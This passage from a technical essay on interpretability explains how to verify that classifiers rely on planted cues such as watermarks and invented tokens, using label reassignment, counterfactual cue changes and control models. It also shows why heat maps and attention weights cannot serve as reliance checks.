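P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(200, n) · 0.8ⁿ · 0.2²⁰⁰⁻ⁿ, summed over n from k to 200,

where C(200, n) is the number of ways to choose n images out of 200. For 172 correct answers (86%) the chance is about 0.018, and for 190 (95%) it is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹.

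A score of 172 looks convincing for a single network, but less so when an experimenter trains many. If she trained 100 networks that all ignored the cue and were as accurate as possible without it, she should still expect about two to reach 172. A threshold of 190 is comfortably high enough to allow for repeated runs. The calculation also assumes that she did not use these 200 images to choose the network or decide when to stop training.

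Once sampling error is out of the way, the gap between a model's accuracy p and the ceiling gives a minimum amount of reliance. Compare the model f with any cue-blind classifier h. Wherever they give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in accuracy must come from inputs where they disagree. Since h has an accuracy of at most p*,

P(f ≠ h) ≥ p − p*.

A model with 95% accuracy must disagree with every cue-blind classifier on at least 15% of inputs if p* is 0.8, and on at least 45% if p* is 0.5.

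The inequality becomes a statement about the model alone if h is the model's answer to each image before the experimenter stamps it. That answer can't depend on the cue, so the inequality applies, and removing the watermark must change the model's answer on at least p − p* of the test images. If half the images carry a watermark, a changed answer on 15% of all images means a changed answer on at least 30% of the marked ones.

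This bound is conservative when accuracy is near perfect. At r = 0.8, a perfect network answers "healthy" for every unmarked scan with a tumour. Because the flips are random, marked scans with a tumour differ systematically from these only in having the watermark, so removing it must change the network's answer to "healthy" on every one. The same argument applies to marked scans without a tumour. Removing the watermark therefore changes the answer on half of all scans, while the bound guarantees a change on only 20%.

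### What it leaves open

The four rules for the watermarked scans no longer fit equally well, because reassignment creates scans with a tumour but no watermark and scans with a watermark but no tumour. If half the scans have a tumour, the rules score as follows.

| Answer "cancer" if the scan has | r = 1 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a tumour | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| a watermark | 100% | 100% | 100% |
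| a tumour or a watermark | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| a tumour and a watermark | 100% | 90% | 75% |

The two mixed rules beat the ceiling because both rely on the watermark. They have the same accuracy, although the first relies on the watermark for scans without a tumour and the second for scans with one. A score of 90% at r = 0.8 therefore shows that the network relies on the watermark for some scans, but not which ones or whether it also uses the tumour. Only a score well above 90% rules out both mixed rules.

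Even a perfect score doesn't show which part of the cue the network uses. Zhou and colleagues' watermark consists of the letters "IMG" in white and four random digits in black. A network could use only the letters, and a correct heat map would then leave the digits dark. Competing features can also shift the probability of "cancer" without changing the answer, and therefore without changing the accuracy.

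### Why absence counts

The ceiling also explains why a correct attribution should fall inside the joint effective region, the positions that any version of the cue could alter. Pixels outside this region stay the same whatever the new label is, so they carry no information about whether the label flipped. A network that exceeds p* must therefore be using information from inside the region.

Reassignment can even force a good classifier to use the absence of a watermark. If only positive images carry a watermark and r is 0.5, the empty corner of a negative image is the only evidence for its label.

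Clark, Oliveira and colleagues note in *Feature salience* (2026) that when a mark could be anywhere in an image, the information that it is absent is spread over the whole image.

Zhou and colleagues suggest two reasons why heat maps tend to miss the absence of a watermark. First, the network may output "negative" by default when it detects no watermark. Second, some methods, such as LIME, hide parts of the image and observe how the output changes, so they can cover a watermark but can't easily add one. Zhou and colleagues therefore report the scores for the two classes separately.

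### Birds

For their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues wanted a hard task that an artefact would make easy. They chose four pairs of bird species that a network often confused, including the common and Forster's terns and the common raven and fish crow, and downloaded 1,200 new photographs of each species from Flickr. Each of the 100 ResNet-34s described earlier was trained on a randomly chosen species pair and artefact type, with r = 0.5 and the artefact added only to the positive class. Each test set had 200 images, and a classifier that ignored the artefact would reach 95% accuracy, or 190 correct, with a probability of around 10⁻⁴⁴. The 70% of networks that passed 95% must therefore have relied on the artefact.

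A correct attribution method should therefore place almost all of its scores inside the joint effective region. None of the five methods did so consistently. SHAP, which estimates each pixel's contribution by comparing the image with other images, did best. It placed 69% of its scores inside regions that covered 40% of the image on average, compared with the 40% expected from random scores. Zhou and colleagues also followed the networks during training. As accuracy rises at r = 0.5, reliance on the artefact must rise too, but only SHAP's scores for watermarks clearly rose with accuracy. The trend was mild or noisy for the other methods and artefacts.

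Even a score well above the random level may not mean that a method has detected reliance. Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the data. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. They then applied five attribution methods to test images with and without the watermark. The marked area received about twice the average importance in all three cases, even for networks trained without watermarks. When they compared the first two versions, the presence of the mark in the test image explained 61% to 70% of the variation in the marked area's importance, and whether the mark had predicted the label in training explained at most 3%.

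Tests of attribution methods need a control model, which is a network of the same architecture trained on data without the cue or with the cue unrelated to the label. If a method gives the watermark the same share of the attribution in both the control and the original model, that share reflects the watermark's appearance rather than the model's reliance on it. Zhou and colleagues found that SHAP gave watermarks a larger share when the font was bigger, which fits this explanation.

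Clark and colleagues' result would be stronger if they had reassigned the labels. They measured performance as the chance that a network gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat. For the networks trained on the predictive watermark, this chance fell from 92% to 79% when the watermark no longer predicted the label. These networks therefore relied on the watermark to some extent, but they could still tell most cats from dogs without it. Some of the similarity between the heat maps may come from the networks themselves being similar. Repeating the comparison at r = 0.5 would remove that doubt.

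### Beer reviews

In the text experiment, Zhou and colleagues used 12,000 beer reviews, 10,000 of them for training, with randomly assigned labels that the articles "the" and "a" indicated. They were testing *attention*, a set of weights, adding up to 1, that a network uses to combine the words of a text. Some researchers read these weights as importance scores. The articles were the only words that predicted the label, but the first network gave them 8.6% of its attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words. The average over 11 training runs was 10.3%.

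In a harder version, Zhou and colleagues added decoys. They made the articles in one half of each review follow the label and changed all those in the other half to a single article, chosen at random regardless of the label. All the networks exceeded 97% accuracy, so they used the right articles, but the attention weights did not reliably show this.

| Position of the predictive articles | Attention on predictive articles (share of words) | Attention on decoys (share of words) |
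|---|---|---|
| First half | 15.9% (4.1%) | 5.9% (3.8%) |
| Second half | 12.0% (3.8%) | 12.6% (4.1%) |

The results also varied greatly between runs. With the predictive articles in the first half, the standard deviation of their share of attention was 25.7 percentage points, larger than the average share itself. In one run, all the attention fell on the predictive articles, and that run alone would have made the method look excellent.

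The network's recurrent layer combines each word with the words around it before the network computes attention, so the weight on "beer" may carry information from the "the" in front of it. The accuracy proves that the network uses the articles in the input, but not that the information is still located at the articles when the network applies attention. This makes the result a weaker test of the network, but it also gives people more reason not to read attention weights as word scores.

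Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, which avoid this problem because one part of the model selects words and another part receives only those words. When allowed to select 7% to 15% of the words, these models selected the articles almost perfectly, except for one variant that tended to pick the first few words of the review at the lowest limit. When there were decoys, the models sometimes selected those and left out predictive articles. Since any one article reveals the label, a model can leave out most of them and still be accurate.

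### Runs that fail to learn the cue

Zhou and colleagues were justified in leaving the 30 unsuccessful bird networks out of the attribution scores, because they selected networks by accuracy, without using the heat maps. Selecting networks whose heat maps looked right would have made the test circular.

Leaving runs out still affects what the results cover. If most of the failures involved faint artefacts, the remaining networks over-represent the obvious ones, which makes the test of the attribution methods easier than the experimenter planned. She should therefore report the failures for each type of cue. The failures may also be avoidable. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained 120 networks at values of r from 0.5 to 1.0, and all of them exceeded 95%.

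Some failed runs are still useful. At r = 0.5, a network with an expected accuracy of 75% must change its answer on at least a quarter of the images, or half of the marked ones, when the watermark is removed. An attribution method that finds nothing in the watermark region across all those images is wrong, even though the experimenter can't tell what the region's exact share should be. There is no such guarantee for a network at 50%, though it may still respond to the watermark in a way that doesn't improve its accuracy. The experimenter could retrain it with more data or a bolder watermark, as long as she reports the first attempt.

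### Other ways to weaken the competition

Choosing classes that are hard to tell apart also weakens the competing features. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, a network trained on all eight species correctly classified only 40 of 100 fish crows and misclassified 37 as common ravens. But a better network might detect a difference in the beak that this one missed, so the difficulty of a pair gives only an estimate of the ceiling. Label reassignment gives a provable ceiling, which no longer depends on the pair's difficulty once r is 0.5.

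An experimenter can also balance the competing features, so that each is equally common under every label. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* does this with its crowded backgrounds. Balancing works well when the experimenter generates the images and controls everything in them. With natural data, she can balance only the features she has identified, and their combinations may still predict the label. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) gives a small set of phrases in the style of film reviews in which no single word predicts the sentiment, yet a model can reach perfect training accuracy by memorising pairs of words such as "very good". Even if the pairs were balanced, larger combinations could still predict the label.

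Hospital data show a similar difficulty. *When More is Less* (2023) combined data from two hospitals and balanced them so that the disease was equally common in both. This removed the direct link between hospital and disease and often improved the models' accuracy on the patient group where they did worst. In many cases, though, training on a single hospital's data still worked better. Label reassignment needs no list of features, because it weakens every feature of the original image, including combinations of features, by the same rule.

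The most drastic option is to replace everything except the cue with noise, as *CENDRe* does with its artificial time series. No competing features remain, so the ceiling is the accuracy of always predicting the most common label. Reassigning labels at r = 0.5 produces the same ceiling for balanced classes but keeps the birds, branches and sky in the picture. This is a better test because an attribution method could highlight many of these other things by mistake.

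### How the guarantee can fail

A large network can memorise the label of each training image. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) trained simple fully connected networks on data with 20% to 80% of the labels changed. After five passes through the data, the networks still gave the original label for 83% to 96% of the changed examples. After 200 passes, they had memorised 96% to 98% of the wrong labels. Their accuracy on clean test data had peaked between the third and sixth pass. The data had no planted cue, but the results show why an experimenter should use separate validation images to decide when to stop training.

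Training accuracy is not evidence that a model relies on the planted signal, and the Colored MNIST results give a small example. The ordinary network scored 87.4% on the training sets. The colour predicted the label correctly 85% of the time on average, and using the digit as well couldn't improve on that, because the colour is more likely to be right when the two disagree. The extra 2.4 points probably come from memorised labels.

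Memorising lowers accuracy on new test images, so it can't push a cue-blind network over the ceiling, but it can hide reliance on the cue. *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2019) argues that a network which fits its noisy training labels exactly will reproduce their error rate on test images. With two classes, its accuracy on equally noisy test labels is then r² + (1 − r)². At r = 0.8 this is 68%, well below the ceiling of 80%. A network that scores 75% might therefore be using the cue, but comparing its score with the ceiling can't establish that. The 68% is not a safe substitute for the ceiling, because networks may memorise less than the formula assumes. For Colored MNIST the formula gives 62.5%, but the grey-digit network reached 73.0%.

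Duplicate images can break the guarantee itself. Suppose a share d of the test images also appear in the training set with the same new label. A cue-blind network can memorise those, and its ceiling rises to

d + (1 − d)p*.

With 10% duplicates, the ceiling at r = 0.5 rises from 50% to 55%. This can happen when an experimenter flips labels by patient but splits the scans at random, so that scans of one patient share a label and end up on both sides of the split. Keeping each patient's scans on one side prevents this. Flipping each copy's label separately also works, because the model then can't use a memorised label to predict whether the copy's label was flipped.

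The cue may also leave traces outside its intended region, such as the dog-shaped hole in the background. Ordinary image processing can leave them too. If software rescales each image by its own average brightness, a white watermark in the corner slightly darkens every other pixel, and a network could detect the watermark from the opposite corner. Zhou and colleagues rescaled with fixed values, which avoids the problem. Saving a stamped image in a compressed format can also alter pixels around the stamp. An experimenter can check for such traces by processing each image with and without the cue and confirming that the results differ only inside the region.

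### The cost in realism

At r = 0.5, the artefact is the only useful feature to learn. A hospital's network would more likely learn a mixture of watermarks and real signs of disease, and an attribution method that works when the model relies on one feature may fail on the mixture. Zhou and colleagues propose their procedure as a "dry run" in which developers, before analysing the real model, train one that must use a known feature and check that their method highlights it. Failing this test is good reason to distrust a method, but passing it is much weaker evidence that the method can be trusted, since the real model's task is different.

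The planted features are also cruder than many real shortcuts. Zhou and colleagues suggest using generative models to insert more natural ones, for instance by repainting part of a photograph, but that would make it harder to tell exactly which pixels changed. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues chose fully synthetic data because removing a feature from a natural image means filling the gap with a guess, which can introduce artefacts.

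Raising r makes the competition more realistic, because the original features regain some of their predictive value, but it weakens the test in two ways. The correct share of attribution is no longer close to 100%, and Zhou and colleagues can only give a range for it. Accuracy also distinguishes between the possible rules less well. At r = 0.9, a network that answers "cancer" for a tumour or a watermark scores 95%, which meets the threshold that ruled out this rule at r = 0.5.

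## Changing the cue and watching the predictions

A score above the cue-blind ceiling proves that the model relies on the cue, but the experimenter can only know the ceiling if she has reassigned the labels. A more direct check, which works on any trained network, is to change only the cue in the test inputs and count how many predictions change. This is easy with a planted cue because she still has the unstamped version of every scan.

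A researcher can add the cue, remove it, swap it for another class's cue, or shuffle the cues among the examples. In the formulas below, x is an input without a cue, x + c is the same input with cue c, and j is the label c indicates. The network's prediction is f(x), and p_j(x) is the probability it assigns to j.

| Change | Measure | Claim it supports | Typical number of test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
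| Add | Share with f(x + c) = j, among inputs with f(x) ≠ j | The cue is sufficient for the answer j | 140 |
| Remove | Average of p_j(x + c) − p_j(x), over inputs of class j | The network needs the cue for part of its confidence in j | 80 |
| Swap | Share with f(x + c) = j, over inputs of another class that have lost their own cue | The cue outweighs the competing features | 200 for each pairing of class and cue |
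| Shuffle | Accuracy with the original cues minus accuracy with the same cues dealt out at random | The network's accuracy depends on the cue matching the label | 1,000 |

If only one class carries a cue, swapping cues is the same as running the first two tests, because healthy scans gain a watermark and cancerous scans lose theirs. Swapping is a separate test only when each class has its own cue.

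Any of the four tests can be run on a single trained network if the claim is only about that network. This is enough for testing attribution methods, because the experimenter grades heat maps of particular networks. To make a claim about the training procedure, she has to train several networks from different random starting weights (seeds). If all s networks rely on the cue, she can be 95% confident only that the share of such networks among all possible training runs is above 0.05^(1/s), which is 37% for three networks, 55% for five and 74% for ten. Three seeds that agree are therefore weak evidence about a fourth, and she should test every network whose heat maps she plans to grade.

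### Adding the cue

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) required networks to pass the first test before including them. They trained classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. Their cues were a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background, and each cue indicated a single class. In one version of the hand data, for example, the tag marked the pre-puberty class.

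Their *spurious score*, the measure in the first row of the table, is the share of inputs that move to the cue's class when the cue is added. They compute it only on inputs that lack the cue and that the network does not already assign to that class. They call a network "spurious" if it scores above 0.85 for any of the cues, "normal" if it scores below 0.1 for every class and all three cues, and neither otherwise.

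An estimated score needs a margin of error before the experimenter compares it with a threshold. If the tag changes the answer for 90 of 100 X-rays, the 95% interval runs from about 0.84 to 0.96, so the true score could be below a threshold of 0.85. With the same score on 140 X-rays, the lower end of the interval is just above the threshold. If the tag changes none of 29 answers, the experimenter can be 95% confident that the true score is below 0.1.

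A high score shows that the cue is sufficient, but the network may use other features too. A network that predicts "pre-puberty" only when the X-ray shows the tag scores 1, and so does one that predicts it when the X-ray shows either the tag or a young child's bones. The score cannot distinguish these networks because it excludes every X-ray that the network already classifies as pre-puberty, and those are the ones where the bones could produce that prediction.

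This matters because Adebayo and colleagues compared the heat maps of spurious networks with an ideal map that marks only the cue. If adding a tag makes the network call a teenager's hand pre-puberty, the ideal map is reasonable because the tag caused the change. It is harder to defend for a young child's hand because the bones may support the same answer.

A low score can also mislead if the experimenter computes it only on healthy scans. In the toy example, the classifier that answers "cancer" only when a scan has both a tumour and a watermark would then score 0, because a watermark alone never changes its answer. It would appear normal, although it misses every cancer without a watermark. To detect this, the experimenter has to include cancer patients' scans without watermarks. Adding the watermark changes the classifier's answer to "cancer" on all of those, so the score rises to 0.5 if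 half the scans show a tumour.

### Removing the cue

In the caption experiment, Kim and colleagues removed the cue by testing their four networks on pictures without captions. The noise in the training captions ranged from 0% to 100%, and at 100% a random word replaced every correct caption.

High accuracy on pictures without text doesn't show whether a network also responds to the word "cab". To test this, the experimenter could write "cab" under a picture of a cucumber and see whether the network's answer changes.

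A fall in accuracy is also ambiguous. If every training picture had a caption, the network may do badly on bare pictures simply because they are unfamiliar. The network trained at 100% noise also saw captions throughout training but could learn little from their random words, so its loss of accuracy on bare pictures is a rough estimate of the effect of unfamiliarity. If the network trained at 0% noise loses more accuracy than this, the extra loss is better evidence that it relies on the caption.

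Accuracy only changes when an answer changes, so the experimenter learns more by recording probabilities for each counterfactual pair. The number of pairs she needs depends on how consistent the effect is. Let d be the average change in probability divided by the standard deviation of the changes. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, she needs roughly

n = 7.85 / d²

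pairs. An effect with d = 0.32 takes about 80 pairs, and one half as large takes over 300.

### Swapping cues

The conflict test makes the cue and the competing features point to different labels. In *Visual-TCAV*, De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) ran it on the classes from the caption experiment. The cues were a "T" for taxis, a "C" for cucumbers and a "Z" for zebras, each in a coloured square of random size and position. They trained five networks, with cues in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the training pictures respectively. Then they tested each network on 200 pictures per class with the wrong cue, putting the "Z" on taxis, the "T" on cucumbers and the "C" on zebras.

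Accuracy fell as the share of tagged training pictures rose. It fell fastest for cucumbers, and the networks classified most of the cucumbers they got wrong as taxis, so the "T" affected those predictions more than the cucumber did, even when only some training pictures had tags. Accuracy for taxis, however, stayed high in every network except the one trained on fully tagged data.

The taxi result is weak evidence that these networks relied more on the taxi than on its tag, because the wrongly tagged taxis carried a "Z", which the networks largely ignored. Writing a "C" on the taxis would have been a harder test. The "T", by contrast, led the networks to classify cucumbers as taxis. A conflict test therefore measures one pairing of class and cue, and its result may not hold for another. De Santis and colleagues tested three of the six wrong pairings that three classes allow.

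The network trained on fully tagged data had learned to classify any picture without a "C" or a "T" as a zebra, whether or not it had a "Z". When a taxi's tag is replaced with a "Z", the network classifies the picture as a zebra and appears to follow the new tag, but it is responding to the loss of the old one. Swapping tags always removes one and adds another, so the experimenter also needs to test the picture with no tag to find out which change matters.

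Their sample of 200 pictures per class is sensible. If predictions follow a cue in 60% of conflicts, a test with 200 pictures has about an 80% chance of distinguishing that from an even split. The weak point is that they trained only one network for each share of tagged pictures, so some of the difference between neighbouring shares may come from random variation between training runs.

### Shuffling the cues

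In a shuffle, the experimenter randomly reassigns the cues among all the test inputs. The same number of inputs carry a watermark as before, but the watermark is no longer correlated with the label. If accuracy falls, the network was using that correlation.

Clark and colleagues' watermarked pictures of cats and dogs provide such a test. In the first version of their data, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had a watermark. Shuffling those watermarks would leave about half of each class marked, as in the second version. The third version has no watermarks, so it serves as a removal test. They started from 4,800 pictures of each animal and trained 25 networks on each version, combining five random splits of the data with five sets of starting weights. They then tested every network on all three versions. The table gives the average chance, in percent, that a network assigns a random dog a higher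 "dog" score than a random cat.

| Watermarks in training | Tested with 80% of dogs and 20% of cats marked | Tested with half of each marked | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks in the top row relied on the watermark. Shuffling lowered their scores by 13.3 points and removal by 6.0. The two tests can differ by more than this, partly because a misplaced watermark misleads a network, while a missing one may only leave it with less information. In the middle row, the watermark had been useless during training, and the results hardly vary.

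A shuffle usually needs more inputs than the other tests, because it measures a difference in accuracy and most answers don't change. If 80 out of 1,000 answers go from right to wrong and 30 go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 5 points, with a 95% margin of about 2 points either way. The experimenter should also repeat the shuffle with several random orders, since one order may happen to leave many cues with the right label.

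### Why a heat map cannot replace these tests

We can use the networks in the table to test whether a heat map that highlights the watermark is enough to show that a network uses it, because their predictions show that some relied on the watermark and others didn't. If it is enough, we could skip changing the watermark.

Whether the watermark had predicted the label in training barely affected the heat maps, explaining at most 3% of the variation in the watermark's importance. When Clark and colleagues included the networks trained without watermarks, the training data explained more, between 8% and 31% depending on the attribution method. But the heat maps gave the watermark the most importance in those networks. An experimenter who compared them with the networks that relied on the watermark would wrongly conclude that the latter relied on it less.

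Attribution to the watermark depended much more on how it looked. Whether a test picture had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in attribution across all three groups of networks. It explained 39% for a simple edge-detecting filter, which doesn't use the network. Clark and colleagues also retrained the networks on pictures that stored bright pixels as low numbers and dark pixels as high ones. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks performed about as well. But for two of the five methods, Gradient SHAP and one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, the watermarked area then received less importance than the same area in pictures without a watermark.

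A second experiment makes it harder to explain the heat maps by the similarity of the networks. Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell animals from vehicles after darkening half of the animal pictures and brightening half of the vehicle pictures. The networks relied strongly on brightness, since their score fell from 96.8 to 64.3 when it was made uninformative. Yet for four of the five methods, the importance of the lightness channel followed the brightness of the test picture and hardly depended on the training data. The fifth method, deconvolution, was somewhat sensitive to the training.

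Adebayo and colleagues found the same problem with their hospital tag. They measured how closely each heat map resembled one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. With the plain gradient method on dog breed classification, the average was 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for normal networks, which had passed the test for ignoring it. People shown heat maps did not clearly reject a reliant network either. In a study with 200 participants, some knew which spurious signals might be present and saw SmoothGrad heat maps of a reliant network. Their median answer was 3 when asked whether they would recommend the network, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

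A heat map therefore cannot serve as the reliance check. An experimenter who used one would accept networks that ignore the cue. The attribution test would also be circular, because a method that highlights every watermark would appear to succeed on every network it was used to select. The heat maps do contain a little information. All five methods gave the watermark slightly more importance when it had predicted the label than when it had been equally common in both classes. But detecting so small a difference requires many pictures and a well-matched control model, and changing the cue is easier.

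### Checking cues that nobody planted

The same logic applies to cues that arise by accident, though the changes are harder to make. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for such cues in text classifiers. In one task, the classifier decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Negative words such as "never" are more common in the training data's contradictions, so a classifier may answer "contradiction" whenever it finds one. Ravuru and Srivastava selected ten such cues from a long list of candidates and checked whether two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, relied on them.

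They begin with a cheap statistical screen. For each cue, they take the examples where it is present but the correct label is not the one it indicates, and calculate the share r₁ that the classifier still gives the cue's label. They compare it with the corresponding share r₀ for examples without the cue, using

z = (r₁ − r₀) / √( r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀) ),

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of examples and r is the share in both groups combined. Suppose a classifier wrongly answers "contradiction" for 18% of 300 examples with a negative word and 12% of 1,000 examples without one. Then z is about 2.7, above the 2.33 needed at their significance level of 0.01.

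Passing the screen doesn't prove that the model relies on a cue, because sentences with "never" may differ from other sentences in many ways. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore make counterfactual pairs. A language model rewrites each example to remove the cue while keeping its meaning, a program confirms that the cue is gone, and another language model judges whether the correct label is unchanged. They count a cue as exploited if the rewriting lowers the probability of the cue's label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is significant at the 0.01 level.

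All ten cues passed the screen for both models. The counterfactual check confirmed nine for BERT and only six for RoBERTa, with the same verdicts for all three training seeds. Stopping at the screen would have meant reporting, without good evidence, that RoBERTa relied on the other four.

The sample sizes varied from 27 to 421 pairs, and the verdict on the cue with the smallest sample is doubtful. That cue combines "always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence with "never", "none" or "no" in the second. Removing it lowered BERT's probability of "contradiction" by an average of 7.4 points, slightly more than for two of the cues that passed, but with only 27 pairs the fall was not significant. Ravuru and Srivastava estimate a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size, and still consider the result consistent with a cue that BERT doesn't use. At their own significance threshold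 of 0.01, the chance is closer to 15%, and they would need about 120 pairs to raise it to 80%, so "undecided" would be a fairer verdict.

Rewriting is also less exact than removing a watermark. A human reviewer checked a sample of 100 accepted rewrites and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 had lost the cue. When several cues occur together, the language model tries to remove them all, so Ravuru and Srivastava treat the measured change as an upper limit on the effect of any one cue.

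Their results for film reviews show how requiring a rewrite to keep the meaning can hide reliance. They found that removing words such as "terrible" moved BERT's predictions by less than one percentage point on average, and concluded that BERT does not exploit these words. But a rewritten review has to stay negative, so the language model can replace "terrible" with "awful", and the rest of the review may be full of complaints. BERT did not need the removed words, but it may still use them. Adding them to a neutral review would be a better test.

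### Hints in prompts

An experimenter can also plant a cue in a question, without changing the training data. In 2025, researchers did this with reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. They asked a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint that pointed to one of the options. If the model switched to the hinted option, they could check whether its written steps mentioned the hint. Like the heat map, the written steps are an explanation that can be compared with a known influence.

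Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may give a different answer the second time even if the hint has no effect. The experimenter has to subtract these chance switches. Among questions where the first answer was not the hinted option, let p be the share that switch to the hinted option and q the share that switch to some other option. With k options, there are k − 2 others to switch to. If chance switches are spread evenly, the share of switches to the hint that the hint itself caused is

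1 − q / ((k − 2)p).

Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions with and without a hint. With the hint, it switches to the hinted option 240 times and to one of the other two options 60 times, an average of 30 for each. Chance then accounts for about 30 of the 240 switches to the hinted option, and the hint accounts for the other 210, or 87.5%.

Chance switches may not be spread evenly across the options. If the hint always points to the most tempting wrong answer, more switches will go there by chance than to the other options, and the formula will attribute too many switches to the hint. Asking every question twice without a hint avoids the assumption of an even spread by measuring how often the model moves to each option by chance. The correction works only for the total number of switches. On a single question, a switch to the hinted answer may still be a coincidence, so the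 experimenter should ask that question repeatedly with and without the hint.

### When the changed input is unfamiliar

These tests all rely on the assumption that the prediction changes because the cue has changed. The prediction may also change because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data.

Suppose the experimenter has lost the unstamped scans and covers each watermark with a grey box. Accuracy falls from 98% to 80%. Some of that drop may be due to the box, which was not in the training data. She can estimate how much by putting the same box over an empty corner instead. If that lowers accuracy to 91%, about 7 of the 18 points come from the box and 11 from losing the watermark. This is approximate because the two effects may not be additive, so it's better to restore the original pixels when the unstamped scans are available.

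Adding a cue can change a network's predictions even if the network never saw that cue in training. In the table of cats and dogs, the networks that had never seen a watermark scored 89.8 on ordinary pictures, 87.1 when half of each class had one, and 84.7 when most of the watermarks were on dogs. If the watermark had only made pictures harder to read, its effect would not obviously depend on which animals had it. The most likely explanation is that it also pushed these networks towards "cat". An experimenter who added the watermark to pictures and saw one of these networks change its answers could easily mistake this for a learned association. To guard against that, she can run the same test on a control model, or add a different mark of similar size and brightness.

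Restoring the original pixels can still produce an unfamiliar input. If the watermark always matched the label in training, the training data contained no cancerous scans without a watermark, even though tumours and clean corners each appeared separately. Label reassignment solves this as well, because it puts every combination of tumour and watermark into the training data, so both inputs in every counterfactual pair are of a kind the network was trained on.

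A difficulty remains when only one class tends to carry the cue, because its absence is then evidence for the other class. This is also why the joint effective region includes places where the cue is missing. For example, if a watermark appears on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, an ideal classifier given a picture too blurred to identify the animal would assign "dog" a probability of 80% with the watermark and 20% without it. If the classifier had no information about whether the watermark was present, it would assign 50%. So only half of the 60-point fall when the watermark is removed comes from losing evidence for a dog, and the other half from gaining evidence for a cat.

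The imbalance is smaller for a rare cue. If the watermark appeared on 20% of dogs and 1% of cats, removing it would lower the probability of a dog from 95% to 45%, and only 5 of those 50 points would come from the missing watermark counting as evidence for a cat. But a network gains less from learning a rare cue. With a common cue, the experimenter can average the network's outputs for the marked and unmarked versions of a picture, weighting each by how often it occurs in the data, and subtract that average from the marked version's output. For the blurred animal and the common watermark, this gives 80 − 50, or 30 points.

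## Training again without the cue

Changing the cue shows how one trained network responds to it. Many experimenters also train a second network and compare its accuracy with the first network's. The meaning of this comparison depends on how they train and test the second network.

One option is to train a control model without watermarks, or with random ones, and test it on the watermarked scans. Its accuracy shows what a network can achieve on that test without having learned the link between watermark and label. If the control scores 50% and the main network 99%, the main network has learned something from its training data that the control could not.

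A *retrained model* gives information about the data. The experimenter deletes the watermark from every training and test scan, keeps the labels, and trains a new network from scratch. If the new network is 82% accurate, the rest of the scan holds enough information for at least that accuracy. But the new network has different weights and may use features that the original ignored.

### Planted words and a control model

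In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues used control models to check that text classifiers had learned a planted cue. They used three kinds of cue, all made of invented tokens (words or parts of words) that never occur in the original texts.

| Cue | Rule for the label |
|---|---|
| Single token | "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1 |
| Token in context | The same, but only if a further token, "contoken", is also in the text |
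| Ordered pair | If both "#0" and "#1" are in the text, whichever comes first gives the label |

Filippova and Ebert's (2022) post, also called *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, gives an example of an ordered pair with the invented words "zeroa" and "onea". The review "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets label 0, for negative. With "zeroa" but not "onea", the review keeps its original label of 1.

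The protocol works as follows:

1. Choose a kind of cue.
2. Make synthetic examples. For each one, draw a text at random from the original dataset, pick a label at random, and insert the tokens that indicate it at random positions. Add enough of these to make the dataset 20% larger. For the two-token cues, also insert a single token into some of the original texts without changing their labels.
3. Make a separate test set in which every text contains the cue.
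4. Train one network on the mixed data and a control of the same architecture on the original data. Check that they do about equally well on ordinary texts.
5. Run both on the synthetic test set. The first network should score close to 100% and the control should score at chance.
6. Apply attribution methods to the first network and check whether they rank the planted tokens highest.

Bastings and colleagues planted each of the three cues in three datasets (short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity), creating nine synthetic test sets. They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time.

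| Network | Lowest accuracy on the nine sets | Mean accuracy | Control models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 99.8% | 99.95% | 50% |
| BERT | 99.7% | 99.91% | 50% |

Learning the cue hardly affected the networks' performance on ordinary texts, where accuracy fell by an average of 0.6 points at most.

### Are the planted tokens the most important ones?

These figures prove that the networks rely on the planted tokens. The control isn't necessary for this proof, because step 2 reassigns labels at r = 0.5, which means a network that ignores the cue can score at most 50%.

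The control checks whether the experimenter carried out that step correctly, but it can miss mistakes. Suppose a bug leaves a double space in every synthetic text with label 1. A network could learn to use the double space, but the control would still score 50%, because nothing in the control's training data linked double spaces to a label. A better control would train on the synthetic texts with the planted tokens deleted and the new labels kept. It would score above 50% and expose the bug.

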